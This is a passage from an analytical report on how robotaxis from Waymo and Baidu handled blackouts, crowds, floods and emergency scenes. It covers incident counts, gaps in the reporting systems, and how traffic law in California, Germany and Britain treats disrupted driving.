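Waymo reported in its filing that 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm, and that they had 1,593 stoppage events. California defines a stoppage event as a stop of 120 seconds or more in which an AV "cannot proceed" without outside help. In over 96% of these events, the car resumed driving by itself.

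Some accounts have mistaken the number of stops for the number of cars. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, and The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, puts the number at nearly 1,600. There were only 829 cars, so they averaged almost two stops each.

The number of stops lasting at least two minutes is a poor measure of the harm they did. A car that blocks an ambulance for 40 minutes counts the same as one that waits three minutes in an empty side street, and a hundred cars that each hold up a junction for 110 seconds are not counted at all. The 1,593 stops counted do add up to at least 53 hours of standing still.

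Waymo says that some of the stops may have been due to congestion, erratic drivers or a stationary vehicle in front, rather than dark signals. It also says that an expert would have to review each stop to be sure the car really needed help. If all 1,593 stops had been at dark signals, there would have been about one for every four or five signals crossed, so the true rate was probably lower. But separating the stops at dark signals from those due to congestion would not show how much of the congestion Waymo's own cars caused. If one robotaxi waits for an answer at a dark signal and three more queue behind it, the log could show one stop at a dark signal and three due to traffic.

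The number of cars that people had to move by hand is less uncertain. If just over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on, up to 64 did not, and SFCTA gives the number as at least 63. Waymo points out that these include cars parked out of the way of traffic. The number moved by first responders is harder to establish. Waymo knew of two, while the city found at least four incidents in which first responders recorded moving AVs. The city thinks its figure is an undercount because first responders have higher priorities in an emergency than documenting a parked car.

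Waymo claimed at a 9 January conference with the commission that its stoppage data was confidential, then released the totals three weeks later. It has not released the location or length of each stop. According to SFCTA, its representatives declined to tell the city's supervisors at a public hearing in March how long cars had obstructed traffic or how many remote operators there were per car. With that information, the city could count how many cars were blocking junctions before and after 5 pm, and check whether they stood on routes that ambulances needed. The 42 incidents are a minimum, because they include only what people happened to report, and the 1,593 stops include both serious and trivial obstructions.

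### Was the fault in the cars or in the company?

Many experts first suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connection, as Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported two days after the blackout. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith considered this and two other possibilities. The assistants might have reached the cars only for the software to reject their advice, or the company might have managed its queue of requests badly. Waymo's explanation, a backlog, best fits a problem with the queue, although some cars could also have lost their connection.

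Smith says that AV companies in general have inadequate systems for sorting and assigning requests when there are too many to answer, and that a poor system can cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone. The number of dark signals the cars crossed gives this some support. Seven thousand crossings between noon and 11 pm is about 11 a minute. If each answer took a whole minute, 11 of the roughly 70 assistants on duty could have handled the average load, even if the cars had sent a request at every dark signal. So the cars must have sent most of their requests in a short period, sent several for each signal, or waited for assistants who were slow or busy with other cities, but Waymo has not said which.

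The order in which the cars' questions are answered also matters. Photographs from that night showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. If four are queueing at a junction, answering the third car's question doesn't help until the first car moves. Sam Gebler, the president of the local firefighters' union, described this problem in KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026), saying that when the first car in a line doesn't know what to do, "the rest turn into paperweights". Smith suggests that clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first, or several together, which is difficult for a system that treats each car as independent.

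Philip Koopman, an AV safety specialist and emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that Waymo's problems during the blackout looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. He thought Waymo could not support so many cars at once and should have suspended service as soon as they began having trouble. Waymo had some warning, since dispatchers had been calling its hotline for about two hours before the surge in requests. During another emergency, in June 2025, dispatchers had called the hotline five times without getting an effective response, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

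An earlier suspension would have made travel harder for people like Cervini, who was trying to reach the airport after the outage closed his train station. But by Waymo's account, the cars were crossing dark signals without notable problems at 3 pm, so the company could have brought them in while assistants were still answering quickly.

In the other argument, Smith puts more of the blame on the design of the cars. For four years Smith has proposed adding a minimum standard for stops to the definition of "minimal risk condition" in SAE J3016, an engineering standard that sorts driving automation into levels. A level 4 system must reach a minimal risk condition without human help, while a level 3 system needs a human ready to take over. Smith says a vehicle arguably belongs at level 3 if it simply pauses in a live traffic lane to wait for assistance where a human driver would not.

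Koopman's and Smith's explanations are compatible, but they lead to different remedies. More assistants and an earlier suspension would have shortened the queue. A long queue would have mattered much less if the cars could have found somewhere harmless to wait, or crossed as at any four-way stop when no answer came. A jammed street may have nowhere to pull over, and crossing without confirmation carries some risk of a crash. Still, Waymo's cars had no mechanical fault, and their software already included the rule they needed.

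### What Waymo changed

By the end of January, Waymo had set up an alert that warns staff of sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives cars there more evidence that a signal is dark. Chinmay Jain, a director of product management at Waymo, told the March hearing that cars in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). The company also gave its hotline staff more training and created a system for prioritizing problems. Another Waymo manager accepted full responsibility for the communication gaps on the evening of the outage.

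Marking the region is a sensible fix for the camera problem because it stops cars from sending a question that had become pointless. Somebody at Waymo still has to notice the blackout and mark the right area, but on 20 December about five hours passed between the first dark signals and the surge. The changes Waymo listed for the commission do not cover what a car should do when it sends a different question and gets no answer.

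Having AVs ask for help less often could also cause problems. Koopman told The New York Times in August 2026 that AVs are bad at recognising when a situation is new to them, and so may not ask for help when they need it. A company that reduces requests in every situation, rather than in one well-understood case, would have more cars making this mistake.

### The gridlock of 4 July 2026

Seven months after the blackout, more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco's waterfront to watch fireworks over the Golden Gate Bridge. According to The Star, Waymo had sent an employee to the city's emergency operations centre, agreed to restrict where people could hail its cars, and provided a team to move any that got stuck. Its cars still began stalling more than two hours before the show. Some ran out of battery, and tow trucks could not reach them through the traffic. The city's emergency management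 department said the cars were not cleared for two hours. Some drivers were stuck behind Waymos for more than three hours.

More than 30 Waymos got stuck in the only parking area for the show, according to KQED. In ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026), passenger Rose Peterson said she saw a long row of Waymos without a single normal car among them. Her car drove over a firework that a man had just placed in the road and lit. It exploded under the car but injured no one. A human driver who saw the man light it would probably have waited.

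Waymo said its cars had contributed to the congestion in one neighbourhood, the Presidio, but that the disruption had several causes. Uber, a competitor, blamed Waymo in a letter to the city. Barmann (2026), in *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF*, notes that more people came than expected and that many of them drove. The bridge closure made the congestion worse. Nobody has published data showing how much of the delay the robotaxis caused.

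Waymo dealt badly with many stuck cars at once that evening, despite having known the date in advance. The evening was a poor test of the blackout fix, because the main problem was crowds and traffic rather than dark signals. Many people in the area lost mobile phone service. If the cars did too, they could not have received help, and Koopman said a few dozen assistants could not free 100 cars at once even with a connection. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026), Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote that the manual overrides, which let first responders take control of a car, reportedly "did not work as designed".

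In his letter, Lurie asked California to make companies demonstrate four capabilities before operating at major events. The four, listed in Chang's *Executive Director's Report* (2026), are keeping cars from being stranded in traffic lanes, adjusting operations in real time, sharing information with local agencies, and proving readiness through tests instead of live deployment.

In October, the city kept Waymo and Zoox, another robotaxi company, out of a large area around Fleet Week, an annual naval event with an air show. KQED's *Thinking of Taking Waymo to Fleet Week?* reported that officials attributed the decision to lessons learned in July. Smith told ABC7 San Francisco that such restrictions could help for a while but were not a permanent answer, because people who rely on robotaxis still have to get home or to work at a hospital. Exclusions also avoid the problem only for events planned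 in a known area, since a city can't schedule one for a blackout or a flood. In November, several Waymos stalled in traffic when heavy rain flooded San Francisco's streets, according to Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026).

### Wuhan and the danger of shared failures

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped in the middle of main roads across Wuhan. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, puts the number at 80 to 100. It reports that the cars lost contact with the company's cloud computers, which triggered a minimal-risk stop wherever they were. Several drivers ran into the back of stationary robotaxis. One passenger was stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours. Neither the emergency button nor the phone in the car brought effective help, and traffic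 police eventually rescued the passenger. Police reported no injuries.

San Francisco's cars could mostly reach their assistants but had to wait for them, while Wuhan's apparently had nobody to contact. In both cities, each car did something that might be reasonable for a single vehicle. Human drivers make many mistakes at junctions, but they seldom all stop at once because they don't all depend on the same software, staff and data connection.

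Average reliability figures may not show this difference. Suppose each car in a fleet of 100 is stuck 1% of the time. If the cars get stuck independently, the chance of finding ten or more stuck at any given moment is less than one in ten million. If they get stuck only when a single fault stops them all, the chance of finding all 100 stuck is 1%. A regulator who looked only at the average would miss that the second fleet would occasionally block a city's main roads, rather than cause scattered delays.

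A fleet's response to losing its connection therefore has to be safe for the whole street, not just for one car. A draft Chinese national standard, completed in June 2026, would require an automated driving system to cope using its own onboard equipment when communications are unstable or remote assistance fails. China resumed allowing new robotaxi permits in July after suspending them for several months, according to *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026).

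Baidu's cars returned to parts of Wuhan in August, mainly in outlying districts with simpler roads. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported that by early September, the company still had not published a detailed explanation of the stoppage or said what it had fixed.

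## What do incident reports show about emergency scenes?

Robotaxis have also obstructed first responders when the power was on and the traffic lights were working. On 8 July 2026 Jonathan Morrison, head of the federal road safety regulator, wrote to driverless vehicle developers about a "clear pattern" of interference with law enforcement and other first responders. The letter (NHTSA, 2026) describes AVs that drove straight into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones.

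Morrison wrote that emergency scenes are not "edge cases", and that a vehicle that can't handle them has a "functional insufficiency". Developers sometimes call unusual situations edge cases, which implies that they are too rare for anyone to have prepared for them. In safety engineering, a functional insufficiency usually means that the system works as designed, but the design isn't good enough for the conditions it meets. For example, a vehicle has an insufficiency rather than a fault if its camera works but its software ignores a flare.

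The letter gives no dates, company names or number of incidents, so it is evidence that these failures recur but not of how often. Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) mentions a Waymo in Dallas that partly blocked fire trucks on their way to a burning apartment building in late May. The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* describes an officer who moved a Waymo in June so that first responders could reach a gas explosion at an apartment building. These reports are so similar that they could describe one incident with different dates, which shows how hard it is to count incidents from the news.

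### What followed the letter

Waymo runs the largest robotaxi fleet in the United States and was the obvious target for criticism. Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) reports that the company declined to comment. Elsewhere, according to Live in the Future's blog post *Waymo Handles 50,000 Emergency Vehicle Encounters a Week*, a spokesperson said that Waymo's cars meet active emergency vehicles about 50,000 times a week in California alone, and reportedly interact "appropriately" in the overwhelming majority of cases.

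The letter has no legal force. In it, the agency told developers to bring solutions to meetings it would schedule by the end of July, and warned that it would use its enforcement powers against those who did not address significant safety concerns. A week later, the agency had not opened a formal investigation into the problem.

On 30 July the agency announced new federal guidance for AVs, the first since 2017, and invited public comments on topics including emergency responders and remote assistance. Fischer (2026) reports in *Green Lights and Red Flags* that the same package allowed Zoox to deploy up to 2,500 robotaxis a year for two years. Kevin Mullin, a California congressman, introduced a bill that would require the agency to write minimum performance standards for how AVs support first responders within two years of passage.

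### The arrest in Los Angeles

On 30 November 2025, a Waymo carrying a passenger turned left through the middle of an arrest in Los Angeles. The suspect was lying on the ground and officers had their guns drawn. Waymo said the car was in the area for about 15 seconds before it completed the turn and continued on its route. The company called the encounter "an opportunity to improve", according to InsideEVs' *‘The Passenger With 0 Survival Instinct Refusing To Stop The Car’*. According to a caption on the video, the police thought their operation was unaffected.

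InsideEVs guesses that the car kept going because its lane was open, no flashing lights marked off the scene, and no officer signalled to it. If so, the car failed to respond to the behaviour of everyone present, though it missed no formal instruction. A driver who saw several officers pointing guns at a person on the ground would stay away without a hand signal. Software that checks only whether each person is in the car's path will treat the suspect and the officers as obstacles to drive past, much as the car that killed Kit Kat treated the woman crouching beside it.

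The passenger could have pressed the "Pull Over" button on the screen, but the software determines where the car stops and won't brake hard in an active lane on request.

### The ambulance in Austin

On a Sunday morning in March 2026, ambulances were heading to a mass shooting on West Sixth Street in Austin. A Waymo going to pick up a rider nearby stopped and completely blocked a street as one of the ambulances tried to pass. A bystander's video shows the car inching forward as a police cruiser pulls up behind it. An officer gets out and talks to the company through the car's speaker. After at least a minute, the car leaves and enters a parking garage, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting*.

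Christa Stedman, a captain and spokesperson for the ambulance service, confirmed that the car "did briefly interfere with access for one ambulance". She said that crews prepare for this, that the officer followed established protocol, and that the delay had no significant effect on patient care or the overall response. Her service is better placed to judge this than anyone watching the video. Its assessment doesn't make the car's behaviour acceptable, because the same delay could have mattered to a different patient.

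The car failed to make room for the ambulance, although it had somewhere to go and eventually drove there. It had stopped in the space the ambulance needed, though stopping is often sensible when an autonomous car can't interpret a scene. Waymo could also have avoided the encounter by not sending a car to a pickup beside a shooting, if it had known about the shooting in time.

### The traffic break on Interstate 280

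In November 2026, California Highway Patrol officers held back traffic on a San Francisco freeway with a rolling roadblock, called a traffic break, so that people could clear debris from the empty stretch of road ahead. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* describes a Waymo that reached the stopped line of cars, edged towards an opening beside the patrol cars, and hesitated. An officer swerved into the gap, and the Waymo went back to waiting with the other cars.

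Other accounts make the car sound more aggressive. According to Maxwell (2026), in *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF*, a video shared by the television station ABC7 shows the car speeding past traffic and coming dangerously close to a patrol car. It also used its turn signal while apparently trying to pass. Potter dates the incident to Friday 6 November, while other reports place it early the following week. The reports agree that the car tried to get past and that the police stopped it with their own vehicles.

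On an open freeway, a car can normally overtake two slow vehicles if there is a gap beside them. Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280*, wonders whether Waymo's software recognises police only when their lights are flashing. But even if the software took the patrol cars for ordinary traffic, the behaviour of the drivers in the front row was another clue. They could see empty road beyond the patrol cars and were not trying to reach it. Like cars stopping side by side short of a hazard, this is much better evidence of a reason to hold back than a queue in which each driver is stuck behind the next. Waiting with those drivers would have delayed the Waymo by a few minutes.

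California's DMV suspended all of Waymo's freeway driving from 11 November. The main reason was that Waymo's cars kept entering active construction zones, though the traffic break contributed, a spokesperson told KQED (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026). Three cars had just driven into a closed section of Highway 101 near Burlingame. Waymo attributed the halt to "recent freeway construction zone encounters", according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). The company also paused freeway driving in other states.

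Waymo had already tried to fix the construction-zone problem. That spring it stopped using freeways and recalled about 4,000 vehicles after 13 incidents in closed work zones, where cars had driven past ramp-closure signs, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*. The cars returned to freeways in late July and early August with software that included "advanced scene recognition", Barmann reports. Similar incidents followed, as they had after the school-bus fix. The DMV says the ban will last until Waymo shows it has taken effective corrective action.

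### No single default would have worked

| Scene | What other people were doing | What the AV did | What would have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles arrest | Officers pointed guns at a suspect on the ground | Turned through the scene | Keeping out |
| Austin shooting | An ambulance crew tried to get past | Stopped and blocked the street | Moving out of the way |
| San Francisco traffic break | Police held back traffic and other drivers waited | Tried to pass | Waiting in line |

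If the car stopped whenever emergency workers were nearby and it couldn't interpret the scene, it would probably have avoided the incidents at the arrest and the traffic break. But this rule would not have helped the ambulance in Austin, and it would make such blockages more common elsewhere. A car that kept moving unless something physically blocked it would cause fewer blockages but more incidents like the first two.

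To choose correctly, the software has to determine which space the responders need. They needed the road ahead of the car at the arrest and the traffic break, but in Austin they needed the space the car was occupying. An approaching siren, an ambulance stopped close behind, or a police officer walking up to the window all suggest that the car is in the way. People facing away from the car and working on something in front of it suggest that it should stay back. These clues can conflict when a fire engine arrives behind a car that is already facing a fire, and the car may then have to reverse or turn into a driveway.

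### How firefighters move a stuck robotaxi

SFMTA described to the state's utilities commission how San Francisco's firefighters try to move an autonomous vehicle at an emergency scene. They first walk up to the car and direct it with hand signals. If it doesn't respond, they contact the company through the speaker and microphone on the outside of the car. The company may then be able to reposition the car remotely. If it can't, it may release control to the firefighters, who move the car themselves.

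Each method works at least some of the time, but the delays add up when they fail. In an invented example, hand signals take 20 seconds and work half the time. Talking to the company takes another 90 seconds and works in two-thirds of the remaining cases, and moving the car by hand takes another two minutes. The average delay is then 85 seconds, but one car in six takes nearly four minutes. A fire department that knew only the average would underestimate the worst cases. The wait would be even longer if nobody answered, as happened during the blackout.

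The procedure also takes people away from other work. If one firefighter in a crew of four is dealing with a car, only three are left to unroll hoses. SFMTA says that these diversions can delay the response and make the scene less safe. They do the most harm when demand is highest. In the 24 hours from the morning of the blackout, the fire department received 801 calls, compared with a daily average of 507.

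According to The Next Web, the news site TechCrunch found at least six incidents up to March 2026 in which first responders had to take physical control of a Waymo during an emergency. One involved an officer responding to a mass shooting.

A human driver who blocks a fire engine is usually easier to deal with than a robotaxi. Live in the Future points out that a firefighter can shout, bang on the window, or get the driver's attention with a look. None of this works if the driver has parked and walked away, and an empty parked car has no speaker through which firefighters can reach anyone. But parked cars are usually at the kerb, whereas a robotaxi can stop in the middle of the street.

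Waymo says it has trained more than 35,000 first responders in person. In December 2025 it added a free online course with GHSA, an association of state road safety offices. In Texas, *First Responder Interactions with Automated Vehicles* (Trefz, Ivie and colleagues, 2025) catalogues scenarios and includes a guide to help responders recognise different AVs. Such training ought to shorten the delay once a car is stuck. But fire and police departments spend staff time learning to manage a company's vehicles, and they have more to learn whenever another company arrives with a different procedure.

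### Are the cars getting worse?

First responders from San Francisco and Austin told the federal regulator at a private meeting that Waymo's performance had been improving but had since worsened. They meant both the cars' behaviour and the company's handling of emergencies, according to Jalopnik's *Waymo's Confusion Around Emergency Vehicles Is Only Getting Worse*. The original report, WIRED's *Emergency First Responders Say Waymos Are Getting Worse* (April 2026), notes that the officials were blunter in private than they usually are in public. California and Texas both regulate AVs at the state level, so a local fire department can generally only ask a company to make changes.

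These officials have dealt with far more incidents than the public has seen on video, and their complaint deserves weight. However, the number of incidents can rise without any car driving worse. If a city's fleet doubles and each car blocks a fire engine as often as before, firefighters will meet twice as many blocked streets, and for them the problem will have doubled. To find out whether the software has deteriorated, someone would need to compare the number of incidents per encounter with emergency crews before and after the change.

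### Which incidents leave a record

Several reporting systems cover AVs, but each was designed to record something other than interference with first responders.

| Record | What gets an incident into it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Federal crash reports | A crash | An ambulance delayed without a collision |
| California stoppage events | A stop of 120 seconds or more in which the AV needs outside help | Shorter blockages, and cars that drive through a scene |
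| California notices of noncompliance | An officer reports a traffic violation | Violations that nobody has time to report |
| City emergency and complaint records | Someone calls or writes a report | Problems that staff mention only by word of mouth |

The federal system focuses on crashes, so it would miss all three scenes compared above, none of which involved a reported collision. California's definition of a stoppage event would also exclude the arrest, since the car never got stuck, and a one-minute blockage like the one in Austin, if it happened in California.

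The notices of noncompliance are closer to what is needed. Since 1 July 2026, police officers in California have been able to issue one when an AV breaks a traffic law, including by entering an active emergency scene. Maxwell reports that the manufacturer must send it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer asks for a priority review. But an officer managing an emergency has to stop to write the notice. Potter mentions no citation for the traffic break, and the highway patrol said it had not been in contact with Waymo before or after. Someone in the front row filmed the incident, and without that footage there might have been no public record of it.

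City records have gaps too, because staff who are busy with an emergency seldom write up every blocked vehicle, as Muni found during the blackout. A paramedic stuck behind a stationary car, for example, has a patient to reach. San Francisco's parking ticket records are much more complete, because officers create a record whenever they write a ticket. Maxwell cites data showing that Waymo received 4,178 parking tickets in the city in 2025.

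### What viral videos can and can't show

Most people know about these incidents from videos. The video of the traffic break received more than 3.3 million views, and the one of the Los Angeles arrest more than 800,000. Videos can be excellent evidence of what happened. The Austin recording shows the car inching forward and the officer using the speaker, and security footage of Kit Kat's death contradicted Waymo's first account.

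Videos are a poor sample of what robotaxis usually do, because someone has to film the scene, think it worth posting, and find an audience. People share a video of a driverless car passing an armed standoff because it is funny and alarming. A robotaxi that pulls over promptly for an ambulance is too dull to share, and so, usually, is a human driver who tries to squeeze past a traffic break.

Suppose that in one year human drivers try to pass 100 traffic breaks and robotaxis try to pass ten. If people post one in 50 of the human cases and half of the robotaxi cases, viewers will see two human drivers and five robotaxis. They may conclude that robotaxis make most of the attempts, when human drivers made ten times as many. To tell which kind of driver is more likely to try, we would also need to know how many of each arrived at a traffic break.

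Videos can also make the problem look smaller than it is. The 40-minute ambulance delay during the blackout became known through emergency dispatch logs. A camera at the scene might have shown only a parked car and a waiting ambulance, and a viewer would have had to watch for 40 minutes to see the full delay.

### The missing denominator

Waymo's figure of 50,000 encounters a week is the closest anyone has published to a denominator for calculating an incident rate. It supports Morrison's claim that emergency scenes are not rare. Live in the Future estimates that about 2,000 of the company's cars are in California, which would mean an average of 25 encounters per car each week, or three or four a day.

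The figure is less useful for judging how well the cars cope, because Waymo has not defined an appropriate interaction and "overwhelming majority" could describe a wide range of success rates. If 99% of encounters go well, the cars mishandle 500 a week in California. At 99.9% they mishandle 50, and at 99.99% they mishandle five. These differences would matter to a fire chief, even though the company could use the same phrase for all three rates.

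Easy encounters can also hide failures in the difficult ones. Most encounters with emergency vehicles probably require little more than slowing down while an ambulance passes. If only 1% of the 50,000 weekly encounters required something harder, such as turning back from a fire or reversing out of an ambulance's way, that would be 500 a week. If the cars failed in a tenth of those and handled the rest, they would still succeed 99.9% of the time overall. The published figures would show only this overall rate, and not the 10% failure rate in difficult encounters that someone would need to assess whether an AV can read an emergency scene.

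A more informative report would separate ambulances passing by from scenes that block the road and show how many times a responder lost 10, 30 or 60 seconds, as Live in the Future suggests. Companies already have much of this information because their cars record where they were and when they stopped. They may not know when a fire engine took a different street to avoid a stuck robotaxi, so the fire department would have to supply that.

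### Comparing robotaxis with human drivers

Some viewers defended the car in the Los Angeles video by saying that Waymo's vehicles have fewer serious injuries per mile than human drivers. InsideEVs links this claim to California's data on collisions and disengagements (when a test vehicle's automated driving is switched off). Disengagement counts do not measure injuries, and a fair comparison of collisions would need human drivers on similar streets at similar times, with crashes counted the same way.

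Even a very good injury-crash record wouldn't show how often autonomous vehicles interfere with emergency responders. If a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and the patient dies, a crash comparison doesn't count the death. But a fleet that prevents many crashes also prevents many emergencies, so a city could reasonably accept some interference. To decide how much, it would need to know how often the cars delay responders, for how long, and what harm the delays do.

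It would also need the same information about people. Human drivers certainly block emergency vehicles when they panic, pull over to the wrong side, or don't hear the siren, and Morrison's letter notes that those who impede responders can face fines or jail. Live in the Future argues that Waymo could already be better than the average driver, but supports this with national figures for crashes involving emergency vehicles, which don't measure how often a driver holds up an ambulance without hitting it.

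A fire department could use cameras on its engines to estimate whether robotaxis delay them more often than human-driven vehicles do. For a month, it could count every vehicle that delayed an engine by more than ten seconds and note whether a human was driving. If robotaxis made up 1% of the vehicles that the engines met but 3% of those that delayed them, a robotaxi would be about three times as likely as a human-driven vehicle to delay an engine. One month might include too few robotaxis for a reliable estimate, but several large cities could combine their results.

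The length of each delay also matters. Live in the Future cites an American Heart Association figure that the chance of survival for someone whose heart has stopped falls by 7 to 10 percent for every minute without defibrillation. Suppose human drivers block ambulances 100 times for five seconds each, and robotaxis covering the same distance block them ten times for two minutes each. The robotaxis would cause 20 minutes of delay in total, compared with about eight for the human drivers.

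## What does the law require when normal driving is disrupted?

Traffic codes often cover anomalies even when the signs and lane markings at the scene do not, because legislators wrote the codes for human drivers, who have always had to deal with sirens, power cuts and fallen cargo. A robotaxi that gets in an ambulance's way, for example, has usually broken a written rule as well as an informal norm.

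### Anomalies in ordinary traffic law

The rules below come from the California Vehicle Code, Germany's road traffic regulations (the *Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung*), and Britain's Highway Code and traffic-sign regulations.

| Situation | California | Germany | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark signal | Stop, then go with caution when it is safe | Follow the priority signs, or give way to the right if there are none | Treat it as an unmarked junction and take great care |
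| Approaching siren | Pull over to the right-hand edge and stop | Clear a path immediately | Let the vehicle pass while still obeying signs |
| Officer directing traffic | Obey the officer rather than the signal | Obey the officer rather than any other rule, but take care | Obey the officer |
| Obstruction in the lane | Keep right, with a short list of exceptions | Let oncoming traffic through, then pass | Cross a solid line if that is safe and necessary |

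A car programmed with California's rule of stopping at dark signals would cause trouble in Germany. Many German junctions have priority signs next to the lights that apply when the lights are off, so a driver on the main road can keep going. A car that stopped there would surprise the driver behind it.

Under California's siren rule, a driver must move to the right-hand edge of the road, clear of any intersection, and stay stopped until the emergency vehicle has passed. Some robotaxis apparently stop without moving over first. Mariano Elias of the San Francisco Fire Department said in ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026) that fire engines have ended up nose to nose with a Waymo that detects the siren but just stops.

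German law requires drivers to form a corridor for emergency vehicles, something drivers elsewhere have to improvise. They must do this when traffic slows to a crawl on a motorway, or on a road outside town with at least two lanes in each direction, even if no emergency vehicle is in sight. Drivers in the left lane move left and everyone else moves right. An AV can use this rule to work out where to move, without copying the vehicles around it.

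All 50 American states have laws to protect emergency workers stopped at the roadside. Most require drivers to move over a lane or, if they can't, to slow down. Since January 2026, California's law has also covered any stopped vehicle with its hazard lights on. If the drivers stopped behind the mattress turn on their hazard lights, anyone passing them must by law slow down, whether or not they understand what is happening.

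Drivers in California must obey a traffic signal "unless otherwise directed by a police or traffic officer". German law ranks an officer's directions above every other traffic rule but still requires drivers to take care. An officer who waves a car into a junction may not have seen every cyclist, so the car must still check for them. California also gives legal force to directions from crossing guards and other people appointed by a local authority if they are wearing official insignia, which software can't detect if it reduces a person to a stick figure.

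The law on driving around a fallen mattress varies by place. British drivers may cross a solid white line, if it is safe and necessary, to pass a stationary vehicle, to avoid an accident, or because of circumstances outside their control. Texas lets drivers go left of the centre of the road to get round an obstruction, after yielding to any oncoming vehicle that is an immediate hazard. California's exceptions to keeping right include a road half closed for construction or repair, but they do not mention a fallen mattress. An AV could therefore pass the mattress legally in Britain, but in California it might have to choose between passing it and obeying the law.

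### What a stranger's wave changes

A volunteer waving cars past a mattress in the road has no official appointment or insignia, so drivers who follow the volunteer's signals must still obey the traffic code. For example, a driver who goes through a red light because a stranger waved them on has still violated the code.

A driver can, however, give up their own priority. In Germany, drivers who have priority must give it up when the traffic situation requires it, but another driver may rely on this only after reaching an understanding with them. Two people can do that with a nod, but it is harder for an AV that cannot confirm what a driver meant. A driver also cannot give up somebody else's priority, such as that of a motorcyclist in the next lane. Britain's Highway Code warns drivers never to assume that flashing headlights are an invitation to go.

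A wave may still affect who pays after a crash, and courts have disagreed about how. In *Sweet v. Ringwelski* (1961), a truck driver waved a pedestrian across a road and a car in the next lane hit her. Michigan's supreme court let a jury decide whether the truck driver had been negligent. In the English case *Clarke v Winchurch* (1969), a bus driver flashed his headlights to let a car out, and a moped overtaking the bus hit the car. The court took the flash to mean only that the bus would wait, and did not hold its driver liable. Liability depends mainly on whether a reasonable person would take the signal to mean "I will wait" or "the way is clear".

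Where courts divide damages by fault, a driver who relied on another driver's wave can owe less, but still owes something. Suppose a crash costs a motorcyclist $100,000, and a jury puts 60% of the blame on the turning driver, 25% on the driver who waved and 15% on the motorcyclist for speeding. The turning driver then owes $60,000, instead of the $85,000 owed if the waving driver's share had fallen on them too.

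An AV company in the turning driver's position would probably find it harder to blame the driver who waved, because the car's recordings would show what its sensors could and could not detect. A company whose cars display an icon inviting pedestrians to cross may also take on the same legal risk as a driver who waves.

### The necessity defence

The law sometimes excuses a person who breaks a rule to prevent something worse. Under California's standard jury instruction on necessity, defendants must show that they:

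- acted in an emergency to prevent significant bodily harm or evil;
- had no adequate legal alternative;
- did not create a greater danger than the one they avoided;
- believed that the act was necessary;
- had reasonable grounds for that belief;
- did not substantially contribute to the emergency.

English courts have a narrower defence, called duress of circumstances, which requires a threat of death or serious injury.

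A driver who swerves over a solid line to miss a child could meet all six conditions. A driver who crosses the same line to avoid a ten-minute wait behind a mattress does not meet them, because a delay is not an emergency and waiting is a legal alternative. Most of what drivers do at a road anomaly is meant to get traffic moving, which the defence does not cover.

The conditions are also difficult to apply to software. They concern what a person believed in an emergency, but an AV's engineers may have decided how it weighs the rules months earlier. A court could ask what the engineers believed, though none of them saw the child or the road. It could also ask whether the company helped cause the emergency, for instance by leaving a car stopped in a live lane.

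California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a manufacturer to certify that its system is designed to obey the Vehicle Code and local ordinances "except when necessary to enhance the safety" of the occupants or other road users. This exception is easier to satisfy than the necessity defence, because it requires neither an emergency nor a serious harm, and it applies to a design rather than to a single act. A company could use it to justify crossing a line to give a cyclist more room. It would be a weak justification for crossing one to save time, unless the company could show that waiting was dangerous, perhaps because the queue stretched back round a blind bend.

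### Why discretion helps people more than software

Drivers who illegally pass a mattress in the road rarely need a legal defence, because usually no officer sees them, and an officer who does will probably think they acted sensibly. Police can use the same discretion with a robotaxi, but it is less useful to a company than to an individual driver.

Suppose a driver has a reason to cross a line illegally once a month, and one crossing in 1,000 leads to a ticket. That driver would get a ticket about once every 83 years and could treat it as bad luck. A company with 4,000 cars that behaved the same way would break the rule 48,000 times a year, get 48 tickets, and have to explain the pattern to its regulator.

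The company's decision also leaves more evidence than a driver's. A person can cross a line once without deciding to do it again, but engineers have to program or train an AV to break a particular rule in particular circumstances. They will usually have documents and test results showing that they meant to. Police officers cannot promise in advance to overlook the resulting violations.

A human driver who breaks a traffic rule may be excused afterwards by someone who can look at the actual road, but an AV's designers need to know beforehand which exceptions the law will accept. Countries tell them in different ways.

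### Germany requires a human to approve

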